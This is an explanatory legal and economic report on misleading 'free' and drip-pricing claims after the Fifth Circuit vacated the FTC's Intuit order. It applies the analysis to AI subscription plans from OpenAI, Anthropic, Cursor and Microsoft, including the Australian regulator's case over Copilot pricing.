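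A later Supreme Court decision does not help the FTC much. In *FCC v. AT&T*, decided on 4 June 2026, the Court reversed a Fifth Circuit ruling that Jones had cited and upheld fines that the Federal Communications Commission had imposed on phone companies. But as the Congressional Research Service explained, a company does not have to pay those fines unless the government wins a fresh trial, with a jury if the company wants one. The FTC's order bound Intuit without such a trial.

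The decision suggests how Congress could restore a role for in-house hearings. Congress could make the FTC's findings provisional until a court has held a full trial, or let the accused company choose between the agency and a court. After *Jarkesy*, some members of Congress introduced bills that would give companies that choice.

### What the court left undecided

Intuit had also argued that the FTC lacked sufficient evidence, applied too strict a test for deception, and wrongly held that the website could not correct the advertisements. Jones did not rule on these arguments. She also left open whether the FTC may still use its in-house procedure for unfair practices, unfair competition, or deception outside advertising.

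She did criticize the order as "remarkably broad". For twenty years, Intuit could not have advertised "any goods or services", including its email marketing software, as free without meeting requirements she considered "arguably unworkable". The court had already vacated the order on other grounds, so these remarks are not a ruling, but any judge the FTC asks for a similar order will probably read them.

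Jones rejected Intuit's request to end the case altogether and listed what might change if the FTC goes to court. The FTC might have to prove that deception was more likely than not (a preponderance of the evidence), whereas judges hearing an appeal from the agency ask only whether substantial evidence supports its findings. The FTC would also have to explain why it still needs an order, since Intuit stopped running the disputed advertisements years ago.

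Judge James Ho joined the decision but wrote separately to object that the FTC makes rules, enforces them and judges violations, a combination he said threatens liberty. His opinion sets no precedent, but the Supreme Court has since resolved one issue he raised, whether the President must be free to remove the commissioners. Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* reports that the ruling ended their independence from presidential authority. Whether the FTC pursues a company for misleading "free" claims may therefore depend more on the White House's priorities.

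### Which parts of the case still bind anyone

The Fifth Circuit's ruling on procedure binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The law firm Cooley wrote in *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) that the ruling disrupts the FTC's enforcement methods in that circuit. Its effect is probably wider, because the FTC Act allows a company to challenge an order in any circuit where it used the disputed practice or does business. This is how Intuit, a Californian company, could appeal to the Fifth Circuit. An AI company that advertises nationally could do the same, so the FTC has little reason to spend two years on an in-house trial over its advertising.

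Companies can still agree to an FTC order. Jones distinguished earlier cases in which the parties had consented to an agency's decision, as a company does when it settles. But a company may hold out for better terms because the FTC's alternative to settling is now weaker.

Bedoya's opinion can now influence judges only through its reasoning. They may adopt his analysis of the small print or of the phrase "simple returns", but they no longer have to defer to the FTC's findings of fact. The older appeals court decisions he cited still stand, including the one behind the strict version of the first-contact rule.

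The FTC has also lost a way to use the case against other companies. Under Section 5, it can seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly does something the FTC has already found deceptive in a contested in-house case, even if that case was against someone else. The FTC could have sent AI companies its Intuit decision to warn them that they risked these penalties, but it can't do so now that a court has vacated the order.

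The state settlement binds only Intuit, and neither Breyer nor the Fifth Circuit decided whether the advertisements were deceptive. An AI company's lawyers can therefore correctly say that no court has held that Intuit deceived anyone with these advertisements, although no court has cleared Intuit either.

### Who can still bring a case

Several kinds of plaintiff could challenge a similar advertisement today. The table gives the usual requirements, although state laws vary.

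| Who acts | What they must show | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act | A deceptive claim, and a violation that is happening or about to happen | A court order to stop, but no refunds |
| FTC, under Section 19 | A breach of an FTC rule, or an in-house order followed by proof of dishonest or fraudulent conduct | Refunds and damages |
| State attorneys general | Deception under state law, usually without proof of intent or individual reliance | Court orders, refunds and civil penalties |
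| Consumers in a class action | Deception under state law, usually a resulting loss, and claims similar enough to try together | Refunds or damages |
| Competitors, under the federal Lanham Act | A false or misleading claim that matters to buyers and harms the competitor's sales or reputation | Court orders, damages and sometimes the advertiser's profits |
| The advertising industry's own review body | Nothing at first, because the advertiser must support its claim | A recommendation to change the advertisement |

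The FTC used Section 13(b) for decades to get money back for consumers. The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that the section, which mentions only injunctions, does not authorise such payments. They noted that the FTC could still seek refunds under Section 19.

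Section 19 is now little help in getting customers' money back over an ordinary advertising claim. The FTC can use it directly against a company that has broken one of its binding rules, but its guide on the word "free" is not such a rule. Otherwise, the FTC must first win a cease-and-desist order in-house, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The Fifth Circuit has blocked the first step for deceptive advertising. Together, *AMG* and the Intuit ruling therefore weaken the FTC more than either would alone. It can ask a court to stop a misleading "free" advertisement, but it usually can't make the advertiser repay the people who fell for it.

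Subscriptions are a partial exception. Under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a company that sells automatically renewing subscriptions online must clearly disclose the material terms before it takes a customer's payment details. A breach of this law is treated as a breach of an FTC rule, so the FTC can seek both refunds and penalties. Many AI products are monthly subscriptions, which makes their sellers more exposed than Intuit was when it sold one-off upgrades. But the law is less useful against a company that misleads people with an advertisement and then states the terms correctly at the checkout.

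Timing is another obstacle under Section 13(b). In a 2019 case against the drug company Shire ViroPharma, a federal appeals court held that the FTC cannot sue under that section over past conduct merely because the conduct might happen again. Other courts may be less strict, but the ruling would be a serious problem for a new suit against Intuit over its old commercials. It could also help an AI company that drops an advertisement as soon as the FTC starts asking questions.

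The FTC was already moving towards the courts in merger cases. After it won an injunction against a merger involving the consumer goods company Henkel, it described going to court without a parallel in-house case as its new approach, according to ION Analytics. So the change of venue need not stop the FTC from bringing advertising cases, and it matters less than the loss of refunds.

State attorneys general are now the most credible enforcers. Intuit itself described state consumer laws as "nearly identical to (or broader than) the FTC Act", and pointed out that the states had obtained money the FTC could not get through its own proceeding. The states can also sue alongside the FTC, as twenty did in October 2026 when they accused the retailer Dollar General of charging more at checkout than it advertised (Gay, 2026, *Florida joins FTC lawsuit against Dollar General over pricing*). In a joint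 case, the states can ask for refunds under their own laws even if the FTC can ask only for an order.

The drawback of large state cases is that they often settle. Intuit signed its settlement about five weeks after the FTC's complaint and had paid the full sum to the fund's administrator by the end of January 2023, but the agreement didn't give other companies a judge's view on when a limited free offer becomes deceptive.

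Consumers had less success in the United States. They began filing class actions against Intuit in 2019, but the company's terms of use required them to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The Supreme Court has generally upheld such clauses, even when they also bar class actions. In August 2020, an appeals court sent the TurboTax claims to arbitration. Intuit then tried to settle with the whole class, but Judge Charles Breyer refused to approve the deal. The case ended in May 2021 with a settlement that did not cover the class.

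Many customers then had only their individual claims, each worth perhaps the price of an upgrade. Some had been demanding arbitration since October 2019, and Intuit settled all those demands by January 2023. In *Legal Proceedings*, a note to its 2025 annual report, Intuit described the amounts in both settlements as not material. A company that spends billions of dollars a year buying back its own shares could regard tens of millions as immaterial, but the description still suggests that private claims put much less financial pressure on Intuit than the states did.

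An arbitration clause binds only the people who agreed to it, so attorneys general, the FTC and competitors can sue a company even if its customers have agreed to arbitrate. For an AI company with an arbitration clause in its terms of use, public enforcement is therefore a larger legal risk than lawsuits by customers.

Canadian customers have got further. In July 2026, an Ontario judge allowed a class action over "free" TurboTax advertising to go ahead on behalf of people who had bought the online software since 2015 (Buia, 2026, *'Bait-and-switch'*). Ontario's consumer protection law does not let companies use arbitration clauses to keep such claims out of court. If the class wins, the court may be able to calculate damages for the whole class without requiring each customer to prove a loss. The judge has not decided whether Intuit misled anyone, and the company denies the claims and plans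 to appeal. The case could produce the first court ruling on whether the "free" campaign was deceptive, though a ruling under Canadian law would not bind an American court.

**Competitors** have the money and expertise to sue, and they can measure lost sales better than most consumers can. If an advertisement is literally true but misleading, they usually need a survey to show how people understood it, much like the Novemsky survey the FTC used. They may also have a reason not to sue. H&R Block advertised free filing for "simple returns" too, so if it had sued Intuit over that phrase and won, the ruling could have been used against it. AI companies that advertise limited free tiers may be reluctant to sue each other for the same reason.

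They may prefer **the industry's own review body**, the National Advertising Division, run by the non-profit BBB National Programs. It reviews national advertising, often after a competitor complains, and asks the advertiser to support the claims consumers would reasonably take from it. This is faster and cheaper than a lawsuit, and the published decisions give other companies some guidance. But the process is voluntary and pays consumers nothing. If an advertiser refuses to take part or follow a recommendation, the division can refer the case to the FTC, which is a weaker threat now that the FTC has so few ways to make an advertiser pay.

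## How does drip pricing differ from a false "free" claim?

Suppose a hotel advertises a room at $199 a night. After a guest picks her dates, a second screen adds a $39 resort fee. After she enters her name and address, a third screen adds a $12 booking fee, bringing the total to $250 before tax. No guest can decline either fee, so the advertised price is $51 too low for everyone.

Intuit's $0 price, by contrast, was true for everyone who could use Free Edition. A homeowner who ended up paying $49 for Deluxe had been misled into thinking she could use Free Edition.

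This changes what a regulator has to prove. A regulator only has to compare the first screen with the last to show that the hotel's price is false. In the Intuit case, the FTC had to work out who qualified for Free Edition and what everyone else believed, which is why Novemsky's survey mattered so much. The remedies differ too. The hotel can advertise $250, but Intuit could not put one correct price in a television commercial because the price depended on who was watching, so it had to explain the condition.

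The two practices may feel the same to the homeowner, because in both she learns the real cost after putting in some work. The FTC also uses similar words for them. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) describes hidden mandatory charges as "bait-and-switch pricing", although a hotel that hides a resort fee is willing to rent out the room.

### When is a charge mandatory?

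The FTC's rule on fees, 16 CFR Part 464, contains a useful test for separating mandatory charges from optional ones. A seller that displays a price must show the total, including all mandatory charges it can calculate, more prominently than other pricing information. It may leave out taxes, shipping and optional extras at first, but must disclose them before it asks for payment. According to a staff guide from the FTC, a charge is mandatory if it meets any one of these conditions:

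- buyers have to pay it no matter what;
- they can't reasonably avoid it, as with a card surcharge on a website that takes only cards;
- it pays for something the product needs to be fit for its purpose and that reasonable consumers expect to be included, such as towels in a hotel room;
- the seller adds it by default, for example with a pre-checked box, so that buyers never really agree to it.

The last two conditions stop sellers from calling a mandatory fee "optional." A resort fee is still mandatory if a hotel charges it to every guest and removes it only for those who notice and complain. But a $200 VIP package with drinks is optional if people can buy the concert ticket alone for $150.

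The guide also covers prices that only some people can get. A theatre may advertise the price of its cheapest seats if people can buy them at that price. But if a discount is open only to some customers, such as members of a rewards programme, the most prominent price must be the one offered to everyone.

Intuit's offer partly resembles both examples. Free Edition was a separate product, like the cheap seat, but the homeowner could not file with it, while anyone can buy a cheap seat. In that respect it was closer to the members' discount, and under the guide's approach "$0" could not have been the main price. This is only an analogy, because the rule has never applied to tax software.

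### What the fee laws cover

The FTC's rule applies only to live-event tickets and short-term lodging. The agency proposed a rule for the whole economy in 2023 but decided to start with the two industries where it had first looked at hidden fees more than a decade earlier, according to the legal blog Inside Class Actions (2024). The rule took effect in May 2025. It protects business customers as well as consumers, and the FTC can seek refunds and civil penalties from companies that break it. The rule doesn't cover an AI company that hides a mandatory fee, so the FTC would have to rely on Section 5 or, for an automatically renewing subscription, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act.

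California's law, SB 478, is broader. Since July 2024, it has prohibited businesses from advertising a price for consumer goods or services that leaves out mandatory charges, apart from government taxes and fees and reasonable shipping costs. The law makes exceptions for some industries, including restaurants. The state's attorney general has advised that disclosing a required fee later is not enough, even if the business does so before the customer pays.

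SB 478's application to software is less certain. The law is part of California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, and in *Ferrington v. McAfee* (2010) a federal judge held that downloaded software was neither a good nor a service under that act. An AI model that runs on the company's own servers looks more like a service, but the company could still argue that the act doesn't cover it.

Since April 2025, the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has required sellers to include unavoidable charges in the price they first show consumers. If a seller can't reasonably work out the total in advance, it must explain how it will calculate the price. The regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), does not have to show that leaving out a charge affected anyone's decision. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first. The Act also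 bans calling a product "free" if the consumer must pay anything beyond the unavoidable cost of responding to the offer and collecting the item or having it delivered.

The CMA opened its first eight investigations under these powers in November 2025. One concerned whether Gold's Gym had left a compulsory joining fee out of its advertised membership price. A software company might do something similar with a set-up fee.

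The table shows how each law would probably apply to the kinds of charge that AI companies use.

| Law | Software subscriptions | Usage credits | Optional upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC fee rule | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| California SB 478 | Probably covered if sold to consumers as a service | Must be in the price if buyers have to purchase them | May be left out |
| UK Act | Covered if sold to consumers | Must be in the price if unavoidable, or the seller must explain the calculation | May be left out |
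| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Covered | Covered if the advertising misleads people about them | Covered if the advertising misleads people about them |

Of the four, only Section 5 clearly prohibits misleading people in the United States about who needs the upgrade. The UK Act also prohibits misleading advertising generally, so a British regulator could challenge a campaign like Intuit's without relying on the total-price requirement.

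### How Instacart's fees undid "free delivery"

The grocery company Instacart offered new customers free delivery on their first order, then charged them a service fee. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2025), the FTC alleged that this fee added at least 7.5% to 15% to an order's cost and that customers did not see it until checkout. Customers who picked up their own groceries did not pay the fee, which is the best evidence for the FTC's view that it was really a delivery fee.

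This is drip pricing combined with a false "free" claim. Unlike Free Edition, the offer was not free for any of its intended customers, because everyone who had groceries delivered paid the fee. The FTC also alleged that customers often spent more than 30 minutes on an order before learning of the fees, according to Grocery Dive.

Instacart agreed in December 2025 to pay $60 million in refunds and to stop misrepresenting the cost of delivery. It also had to disclose its subscription terms clearly and get customers' informed consent before charging them. Insurance Journal's *Instacart to Pay $60 Million in FTC Consumer Protection Case* (2025) reported that the company denied any wrongdoing. The FTC said the refunds would go to people Instacart had charged for its Instacart+ membership without their consent. It did not mention refunds for people who had paid only the service fee. That fits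 the limits on the FTC's powers, since the law on online subscriptions gives it a way to get refunds that it usually lacks for a false "free" claim alone.

### A harder case: Doxo's delivery fee

Doxo runs a website where people can pay bills from many companies. In May 2026, a federal court in Seattle went through its payment process screen by screen in *Federal Trade Commission v. Doxo, Inc* (2026). A customer with a $100 medical bill entered the amount, her billing details, a new password and her card number. The last screen showed a total of $104.94, with a $4.94 delivery fee in smaller, light grey type. Doxo offered to remove the fee if she subscribed to doxoPLUS for $5.99 a month.

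The FTC argued that Doxo's buttons, such as "Pay Bill", led people to expect to pay only the amount they had entered. But customers who linked their bank account to Doxo paid no delivery fee, so some people could pay a $100 bill for $100. The court found the phrases "Pay Bill" and "Amount to pay" ambiguous and left the claim for trial. Doxo had also never advertised a price of its own, so there was none to compare with the final total.

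The FTC did better on the subscription, where the court found Doxo liable on two claims. In August 2026, Doxo and two co-founders agreed to settle without admitting or denying the allegations, and the company agreed to pay $2.1 million, according to Orrick's *FTC announces proposed $2.1M settlement over allegedly misleading bill-payment advertisements and fees* (2026). The proposed order, which still needed the court's approval, would forbid them to misrepresent what customers will pay or what a fee is for. Because of the settlement, no court will decide whether the late fee was deceptive.

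### Other enforcement in 2026

The FTC's case against the ticket company StubHub shows how much easier enforcement is with a specific rule. In April this year, StubHub agreed to pay $10 million over prices it displayed in the days after the fee rule took effect. The FTC alleged that StubHub left the total price out of the first three places where customers saw prices. Refunds go to people who bought tickets during only three days in May 2025. The proposed order also covers the price of "any good or service" StubHub sells. Jones criticized similar breadth in the Intuit order, but StubHub agreed to these terms.

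The FTC can also obtain more relief by working with states. In the same month, the FTC and Maryland's attorney general settled with Lindsay Automotive Group, whose dealerships had allegedly advertised low car prices and then charged most buyers hundreds or thousands of dollars more. More than $75 million in charges may be eligible for refunds, which Maryland will administer, according to *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026).

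The pending case closest to AI subscriptions is against Toast, which sells software and payment services to restaurants. The FTC and eight states sued it in October, according to Claims Journal's *Toast Sued by FTC For Misleading Customers on Subscriptions* (2026). They allege hidden and unauthorised fees, unwanted add-ons and misleading claims about costs and customer support, but Newsroom America's *FTC and Nine States Sue Toast Inc. Over Hidden Fees* (2026) noted that the complaint was redacted. Toast says the FTC ignored evidence of how far restaurants negotiate their contracts (Hawley, *Toast gets sued by the FTC*, 2026). That defence could help AI companies with large business customers, who can hardly claim to be surprised by a fee they negotiated, but it would not help with individuals who sign up online.

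### What experiments show about late fees

StubHub tested the effect of showing fees late a decade before the FTC's case, in an experiment reported in *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary, Sweeney and colleagues, 2021). In August 2015, StubHub randomly showed some of its US visitors prices that included all fees from the start, and showed others the fees only at checkout. The visitors who saw the fees late spent about 21% more and were about 14% more likely to buy. They also chose more expensive tickets, which accounted for at least 28% of the difference in revenue. StubHub then switched the whole site to showing fees only at checkout.

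This is strong evidence because StubHub assigned real customers at random and varied only when they saw the fees. Showing fees late also interfered with search. Customers who saw the fees late were more likely to go back and look at other tickets, presumably because they had to reach checkout to find out what each one cost. Even experienced users responded to the late disclosure, so learning how the site worked did not fully protect them.

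The experiment is less clear about sunk effort, because sales figures alone can't show why people bought. Some may have bought to avoid wasting the time they had spent choosing a ticket. Others may have overlooked the fee, or accepted it because they were already looking forward to the concert.

Laboratory studies offer limited evidence. In *Consumer Reactions to Drip Pricing* (2020), Santana, Dallas and Morwitz had people choose between sellers, such as a discount airline with a low fare and high charges for extras and a full-service airline with a higher fare. Participants who saw the charges late were more likely to pick the low fare, even when it cost more with the extras they wanted. Many kept it when they could have switched, although they were less satisfied. The researchers gave several reasons, including inertia and a belief that the other seller's charges would be just as high,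 so even here effort is only part of the explanation.

This study matters for AI because the charges were optional. It suggests that late disclosure can lead people to a worse choice even when no fee is mandatory, so the harm is not limited to charges the law classes as mandatory. But participants in such experiments usually make a short, imaginary purchase, so they have less reason to shop around than people spending their own money.

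None of these results provides an estimate for AI subscriptions. A concert ticket is a single purchase with a deadline, whereas a subscriber sees the full charge on her first bill and can cancel. That should limit the damage from a hidden monthly fee, unless she has already moved her work into the product or does not check her bills. The StubHub experiment also did not test how people behave when they wrongly think they qualify for a free product, because every buyer owed the fees.

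### How strong is the pull of "free"?

A different experiment helps explain why companies prefer a free offer to a very cheap one. In *Zero as a Special Price* (2007), Shampanier, Mazar and Ariely sold chocolates to passers-by. When a Lindt truffle cost 15 cents and a Hershey's Kiss cost 1 cent, about 27% of the people who took a chocolate chose the Kiss. When they cut both prices by a cent, making the Kiss free, that share rose to about 69%, although the truffle still cost 14 cents more.

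The effect also appeared in a cafeteria where the price of the chocolate went onto the customer's lunch bill, so not wanting to search for coins is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In another test, most people preferred a free $10 gift voucher to a $20 voucher for $7, even though the second would have left them $3 better off.

These results support the FTC's presumption that a "free" claim is material, since a price of zero changed choices far more than a one-cent cut should have. They don't show that anybody was deceived, because the chocolate was free for everyone who wanted it and people could see both prices. They also don't show how long the attraction lasts. Someone choosing an AI product can try the free tier for a week and notice that it is too weak for her work, while someone choosing a chocolate at a till has less chance to test it first. The experiment does suggest that an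 AI company gains more from advertising "$0" than "$1", so it has a reason to keep a free tier even if few people find it sufficient.

### The case for charging separately

Separate charges can be good for customers. A sports venue that rents binoculars separately doesn't make every spectator pay for them, and a software company that charges heavy users more can offer light users a lower price. A free tier similarly lets people who would never have paid use the product. Intuit's 14 million free filers benefited from this even if its advertising misled others.

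Defenders of fees can also argue that hotels earning $51 a night from fees may compete for guests by cutting the room rate, so the total stays about the same. If so, requiring hotels to show the total would change how prices look more than what people pay.

The first argument is convincing for optional charges but doesn't justify hiding a mandatory one, because nobody can save money by declining it. The second argument depends on people being able to compare totals. If a rival advertises a similar room at its full price of $240, it looks $41 more expensive than the $199 room, although its total is $10 lower. The rival may lose guests until it hides its fees too.

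Competition alone may not eliminate hidden charges. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, used an economic model to show why a rival may not expose them. Customers who understand the charges can buy the cheap basic product and avoid the expensive extras, so the rival would have spent money teaching people to exploit the other company's low price. This argument applies more to charges that careful customers can avoid, such as AI usage fees, than to mandatory ones, such as resort fees.

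In its press release *Federal Trade Commission Announces Bipartisan Rule Banning Junk Ticket and Hotel Fees*, the FTC estimated that the rule would save consumers up to 53 million hours a year of searching for the total price, worth more than $11 billion over a decade. This forecast was made before the rule took effect, so it is weaker evidence than the StubHub experiment. It may also understate the benefit, because it counts only saved time and people who can compare prices may also pay less.

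### Which AI charges are drip pricing?

The FTC's four conditions are a good test for AI products, even though the rule does not cover such products. The test should start with whether a customer can get the advertised product at the advertised price.

A company that advertises a plan at $20 a month and adds a compulsory $3 "model access fee" at checkout is using drip pricing, because nobody can subscribe for $20. So is a company that advertises a business plan at $25 per user but reveals late that customers must pay for at least five users, which makes the minimum price $125.

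Whether **usage credits** are a mandatory charge depends on what the advertised price includes. If a company advertises a video generator for $20, and a subscriber discovers after paying that she can't make any videos without buying credits, the credits are mandatory. If the $20 covers 50 videos and she may buy more, the extra credits are optional. Advertising that second plan as "unlimited" could still be deceptive, but the problem would be a false claim about the product rather than a hidden part of its price.

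Automatic charges are harder to classify. If a company bills a subscriber extra by default once she reaches her limit, she hasn't really agreed to the charge, which resembles a pre-checked box. If she turned on extra billing herself after seeing the rate, the charge is an optional purchase, even if the bill is larger than she expected.

An optional higher tier is not drip pricing. Someone who reaches a free chatbot's daily limit and sees an offer to upgrade for $20 can decline and pay nothing. She may still have a complaint like the TurboTax homeowner's if the advertising led her to expect that the free version would do what she needed. But a rule about total prices would not help her, because the free version did cost $0.

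Some companies could use a paid tier to disguise a mandatory charge, though. For example, a "free" AI résumé writer could let people spend half an hour on a résumé and then charge all of them $5 to download or copy it. The company might call this an upgrade, but a résumé that nobody can take off the website is of little use, so the $5 is a mandatory charge and the product isn't free for anyone.

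## When is an AI product advertised as "free" or "unlimited" misleading?

Intuit turned people away from its free product based on their tax situations, but the companies behind AI assistants rarely exclude people in a similar way. Nearly anyone can open a free account with OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, though the companies limit how much free users can do, which models they can use and which features they get. Calling the account "free" is therefore usually accurate, but an advertisement may be misleading if it shows a task that requires a paid plan.

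### What free users of ChatGPT and Claude get

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* opens with "ChatGPT is free to use". In early December 2026, free users could send as many "everyday text messages" as they liked, subject to safeguards against abuse. Creating images, uploading files and analysing data each had a separate limit. OpenAI gave no figures for these limits and warned that they could change. Users who reached a limit saw when they could try again, and might also see an offer to upgrade. An early November version of the FAQ illustrated these notices with a "Get Plus" button, which leads to one of OpenAI's paid plans.

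ChatGPT also limits the length of a single conversation. Someone revising a long report may reach the limit. She can start a new conversation immediately, but the summary that ChatGPT carries over may leave out an instruction she gave earlier.

Free ChatGPT users get weaker models than subscribers to the more expensive plans. At the end of October, OpenAI was introducing GPT-6 for Plus and higher plans, while free users stayed on GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in an older family, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. Subscribers to Go, the cheapest paid plan, also stayed on Luna. Free users can press a "Think" button for harder questions, but this only gives Luna more time. The free voice mode also defaults to a smaller model, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026).

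Some free users see ads, which OpenAI began testing in the United States in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, they can turn the ads off, but they then get fewer messages a day and lose some tools, such as image generation. If they reach their limit, they may see a banner offering a paid plan or the option to turn ads back on. So where OpenAI shows ads, unlimited free messages seem to depend on accepting them. OpenAI does not mention this exception in the FAQ where it promises unlimited messages.

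Anthropic limits how many messages free users can send to Claude. In November 2025, this limit reset every five hours and varied with demand, according to Anthropic's *About Free Claude Usage*. People reach a limit faster with some models, long chats or large files, according to a footnote to Anthropic's plans. Free users can make documents and slides, but only subscribers can schedule tasks for Claude to do later. Subscribers also have limits, including one that resets every five hours and others that reset weekly.

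### How the wording of the offers compares with the limits

The table compares some of the companies' claims with the restrictions they stated elsewhere on the same page or on another one.

| Plan and date | Claim | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, August 2026 | "unlimited text chats" | Abuse safeguards, and separate limits on files, images and other tools |
| ChatGPT Free, June 2026 | "Intelligence for everyday tasks" | The word "limited" in all six lines describing the plan |
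| ChatGPT Pro, June 2026 | "Unlimited and faster image creation" | Abuse safeguards |
| Claude Max, August 2025 | "5x or 20x more usage per session than Pro" | "Additional usage limits apply" |

OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the unlimited chats near the top and put the restrictions much further down, under a heading about safety and availability. That would be a poor place for an important condition, but the headline claim is fairly careful. The word "text" comes right after "unlimited", so few reasonable readers would expect unlimited images.

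Whether the abuse safeguards make "unlimited" misleading depends on how OpenAI uses them. Hardly anyone would feel cheated if the safeguards stopped only automated accounts and people who resell access. But if they also stopped a student who had been asking questions all evening, "unlimited" would be false for her. OpenAI publishes no threshold in the FAQ, so users can't tell from it whether the safeguards would also stop ordinary use like hers.

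The June version of OpenAI's *Pricing* was much more open about limits than Intuit's home page, which advertised "FREE guaranteed". A visitor could see immediately that the free plan had limits, but not whether she could upload two files a day or fifty. In January 2026, the programmer Simon Willison similarly complained that OpenAI's plan comparison showed every account as having access to GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model, without making the limits clear.

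The most expensive plans also need careful reading. In June, OpenAI offered Pro subscribers unlimited use of GPT-5.3, an older model than the GPT-5.5 it was advertising on the same page. By late October, it was stating plainly that the $200 Pro plan did not include unlimited use of GPT-6 Pro. When subscribers used up their weekly allowance of that model, ChatGPT switched them to an older one. A buyer who remembers only that Pro is "unlimited" could easily assume that this includes the best model, which is probably why she bought the plan.

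### Disputes over "unlimited" and changed allowances

The closest American precedent is a 2014 case in which the FTC sued AT&T for selling "unlimited" data plans and then sharply slowing the connections of customers who had used as little as two gigabytes in a month. These customers could still, in a sense, use as much data as they liked, but many could no longer stream video. AT&T settled in 2019 for $60 million and agreed to disclose such restrictions prominently if it called a plan unlimited. The settlement did not decide whether AT&T had deceived its customers, and it came two years before the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to obtain refunds. Still, the FTC's argument applies easily to an AI company that keeps answering a heavy user's questions but switches her to a much weaker model.

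Cursor, an AI coding program, had a dispute of this kind in 2025. Its $20 plan had included 500 fast requests a month, followed by unlimited slower ones. In June, its maker, Anysphere, replaced the 500 requests with $20 worth of AI use at the prices that software developers pay. Anysphere estimated that this would cover about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4 for a typical user. The plan remained unlimited only for people who let Cursor choose the model. Some customers used up their allowance within days and then received unexpected charges. In July, Anysphere apologised for explaining the change badly and offered to refund unexpected charges from the previous three weeks.

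Cursor's customers had a stronger complaint than someone who hits a cap on a free plan, because they had already paid and had built their work around the old allowance. Anysphere did have a reason for the change. A request might be a single question or might start an hour of work by the model, so a fixed number of requests was a poor measure of what each customer cost. Its mistake was to keep calling the plan "unlimited" when many people would now run out.

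Anthropic's Max plan shows how advertising a multiple can mislead even without the word "unlimited". In May 2025, Anthropic offered "5x or 20x more usage than Pro", its cheaper plan. By August, it had changed this to "per session", where a session lasts five hours, and was introducing weekly limits. Anthropic told Pro subscribers to expect 40 to 80 hours a week with Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Code, its programming tool, compared with 240 to 480 hours on the largest Max plan. Someone who paid $200 a month instead of $20 could therefore get twenty times as much usage in one session but only about six times as much in a week.

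The new wording was accurate, and Anthropic expected the weekly limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. But that share is not very reassuring, because people buy the largest plan to use it heavily. Buyers also need to know how long a session lasts, and that a weekly limit exists, to judge what "20x" is worth to them.

### The Australian case against Microsoft

In October 2025, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft over how it added Copilot, its AI assistant, to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family. These are the home subscription plans that include Word and Excel.

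Some facts are not in dispute. Microsoft added Copilot to both plans in Australia on 31 October 2024 and raised their prices. According to the ACCC, the annual price of the Personal plan rose 45%, from A$109 to A$159, and that of the Family plan rose 29%, from A$139 to A$179. Microsoft announced the change in a blog post and sent two emails to existing subscribers whose plans renewed automatically. It did not mention in any of these that it also offered "Classic" plans without Copilot at the previous prices.

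The ACCC alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million customers by telling them, in effect, to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Subscribers could find the Classic plan only by going to their account, selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. The ACCC also alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid the plan to keep more people on the more expensive one. PPC Land reported that the provisions the ACCC relies on include a ban on false claims that a consumer needs a service.

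The regulator gave the example of a customer who bought the Personal plan in April 2024. In January 2025, Microsoft emailed her about the new AI features and the higher price. About a week before her renewal date, Microsoft emailed her again to say it would charge her A$159 unless she cancelled. Her plan then renewed at that price, and she never learned that she could have kept paying A$109.

In November 2025, Microsoft (2025) apologised and admitted it "could have been clearer" about the plan without AI. It offered to refund the price difference to subscribers who switched to that plan, Classic, by the end of the year. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* relayed an estimate that the refunds could cost up to A$175 million if a large share of subscribers switched. The law firm Maddocks (2025) noted that the refunds were not part of a settlement, and the ACCC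 continued to seek penalties. For each breach, a court can impose A$50 million or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is greater, or 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach if the benefit cannot be calculated.

Microsoft has since filed a defence, which Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) describes. Its main arguments are:

- People who subscribe to software expect it to change, so adding Copilot was part of what they had signed up for.
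- Classic was a temporary "retention offer" for people who were about to leave. It would not receive new AI features, so Microsoft did not consider it an equivalent plan.
- The emails told subscribers that they could manage or cancel their plans.
- Microsoft mentioned the Classic plans in a blog post and a support article in January 2025.

The second argument is the most serious. A gym that offers a discount to members who try to leave does not usually have to advertise it to everyone else. If the court sees Classic as that kind of offer, Microsoft could reasonably have kept quiet about it. But a gym that tells members they must pay more or leave, when they could keep their old membership at the old price, has misled them about their choices. The case therefore depends heavily on whether ordinary subscribers thought the emails listed all their options. Maddocks thinks many would have, and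 expects Microsoft to have difficulty defending its position.

The argument about the January blog post has a weakness similar to that of Intuit's claim that its website corrected its advertisements. A subscriber who has just read that she can pay or cancel has little reason to look for a third option.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a judgment or settlement, so the allegations of misleading and deliberate conduct remain unproven. Other regulators are investigating the same price rise. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) announced an investigation in June and is also considering whether Microsoft put unfair pressure on subscribers. Britain's CMA opened its investigation in July and has made no finding, according to its *Microsoft* (2026).

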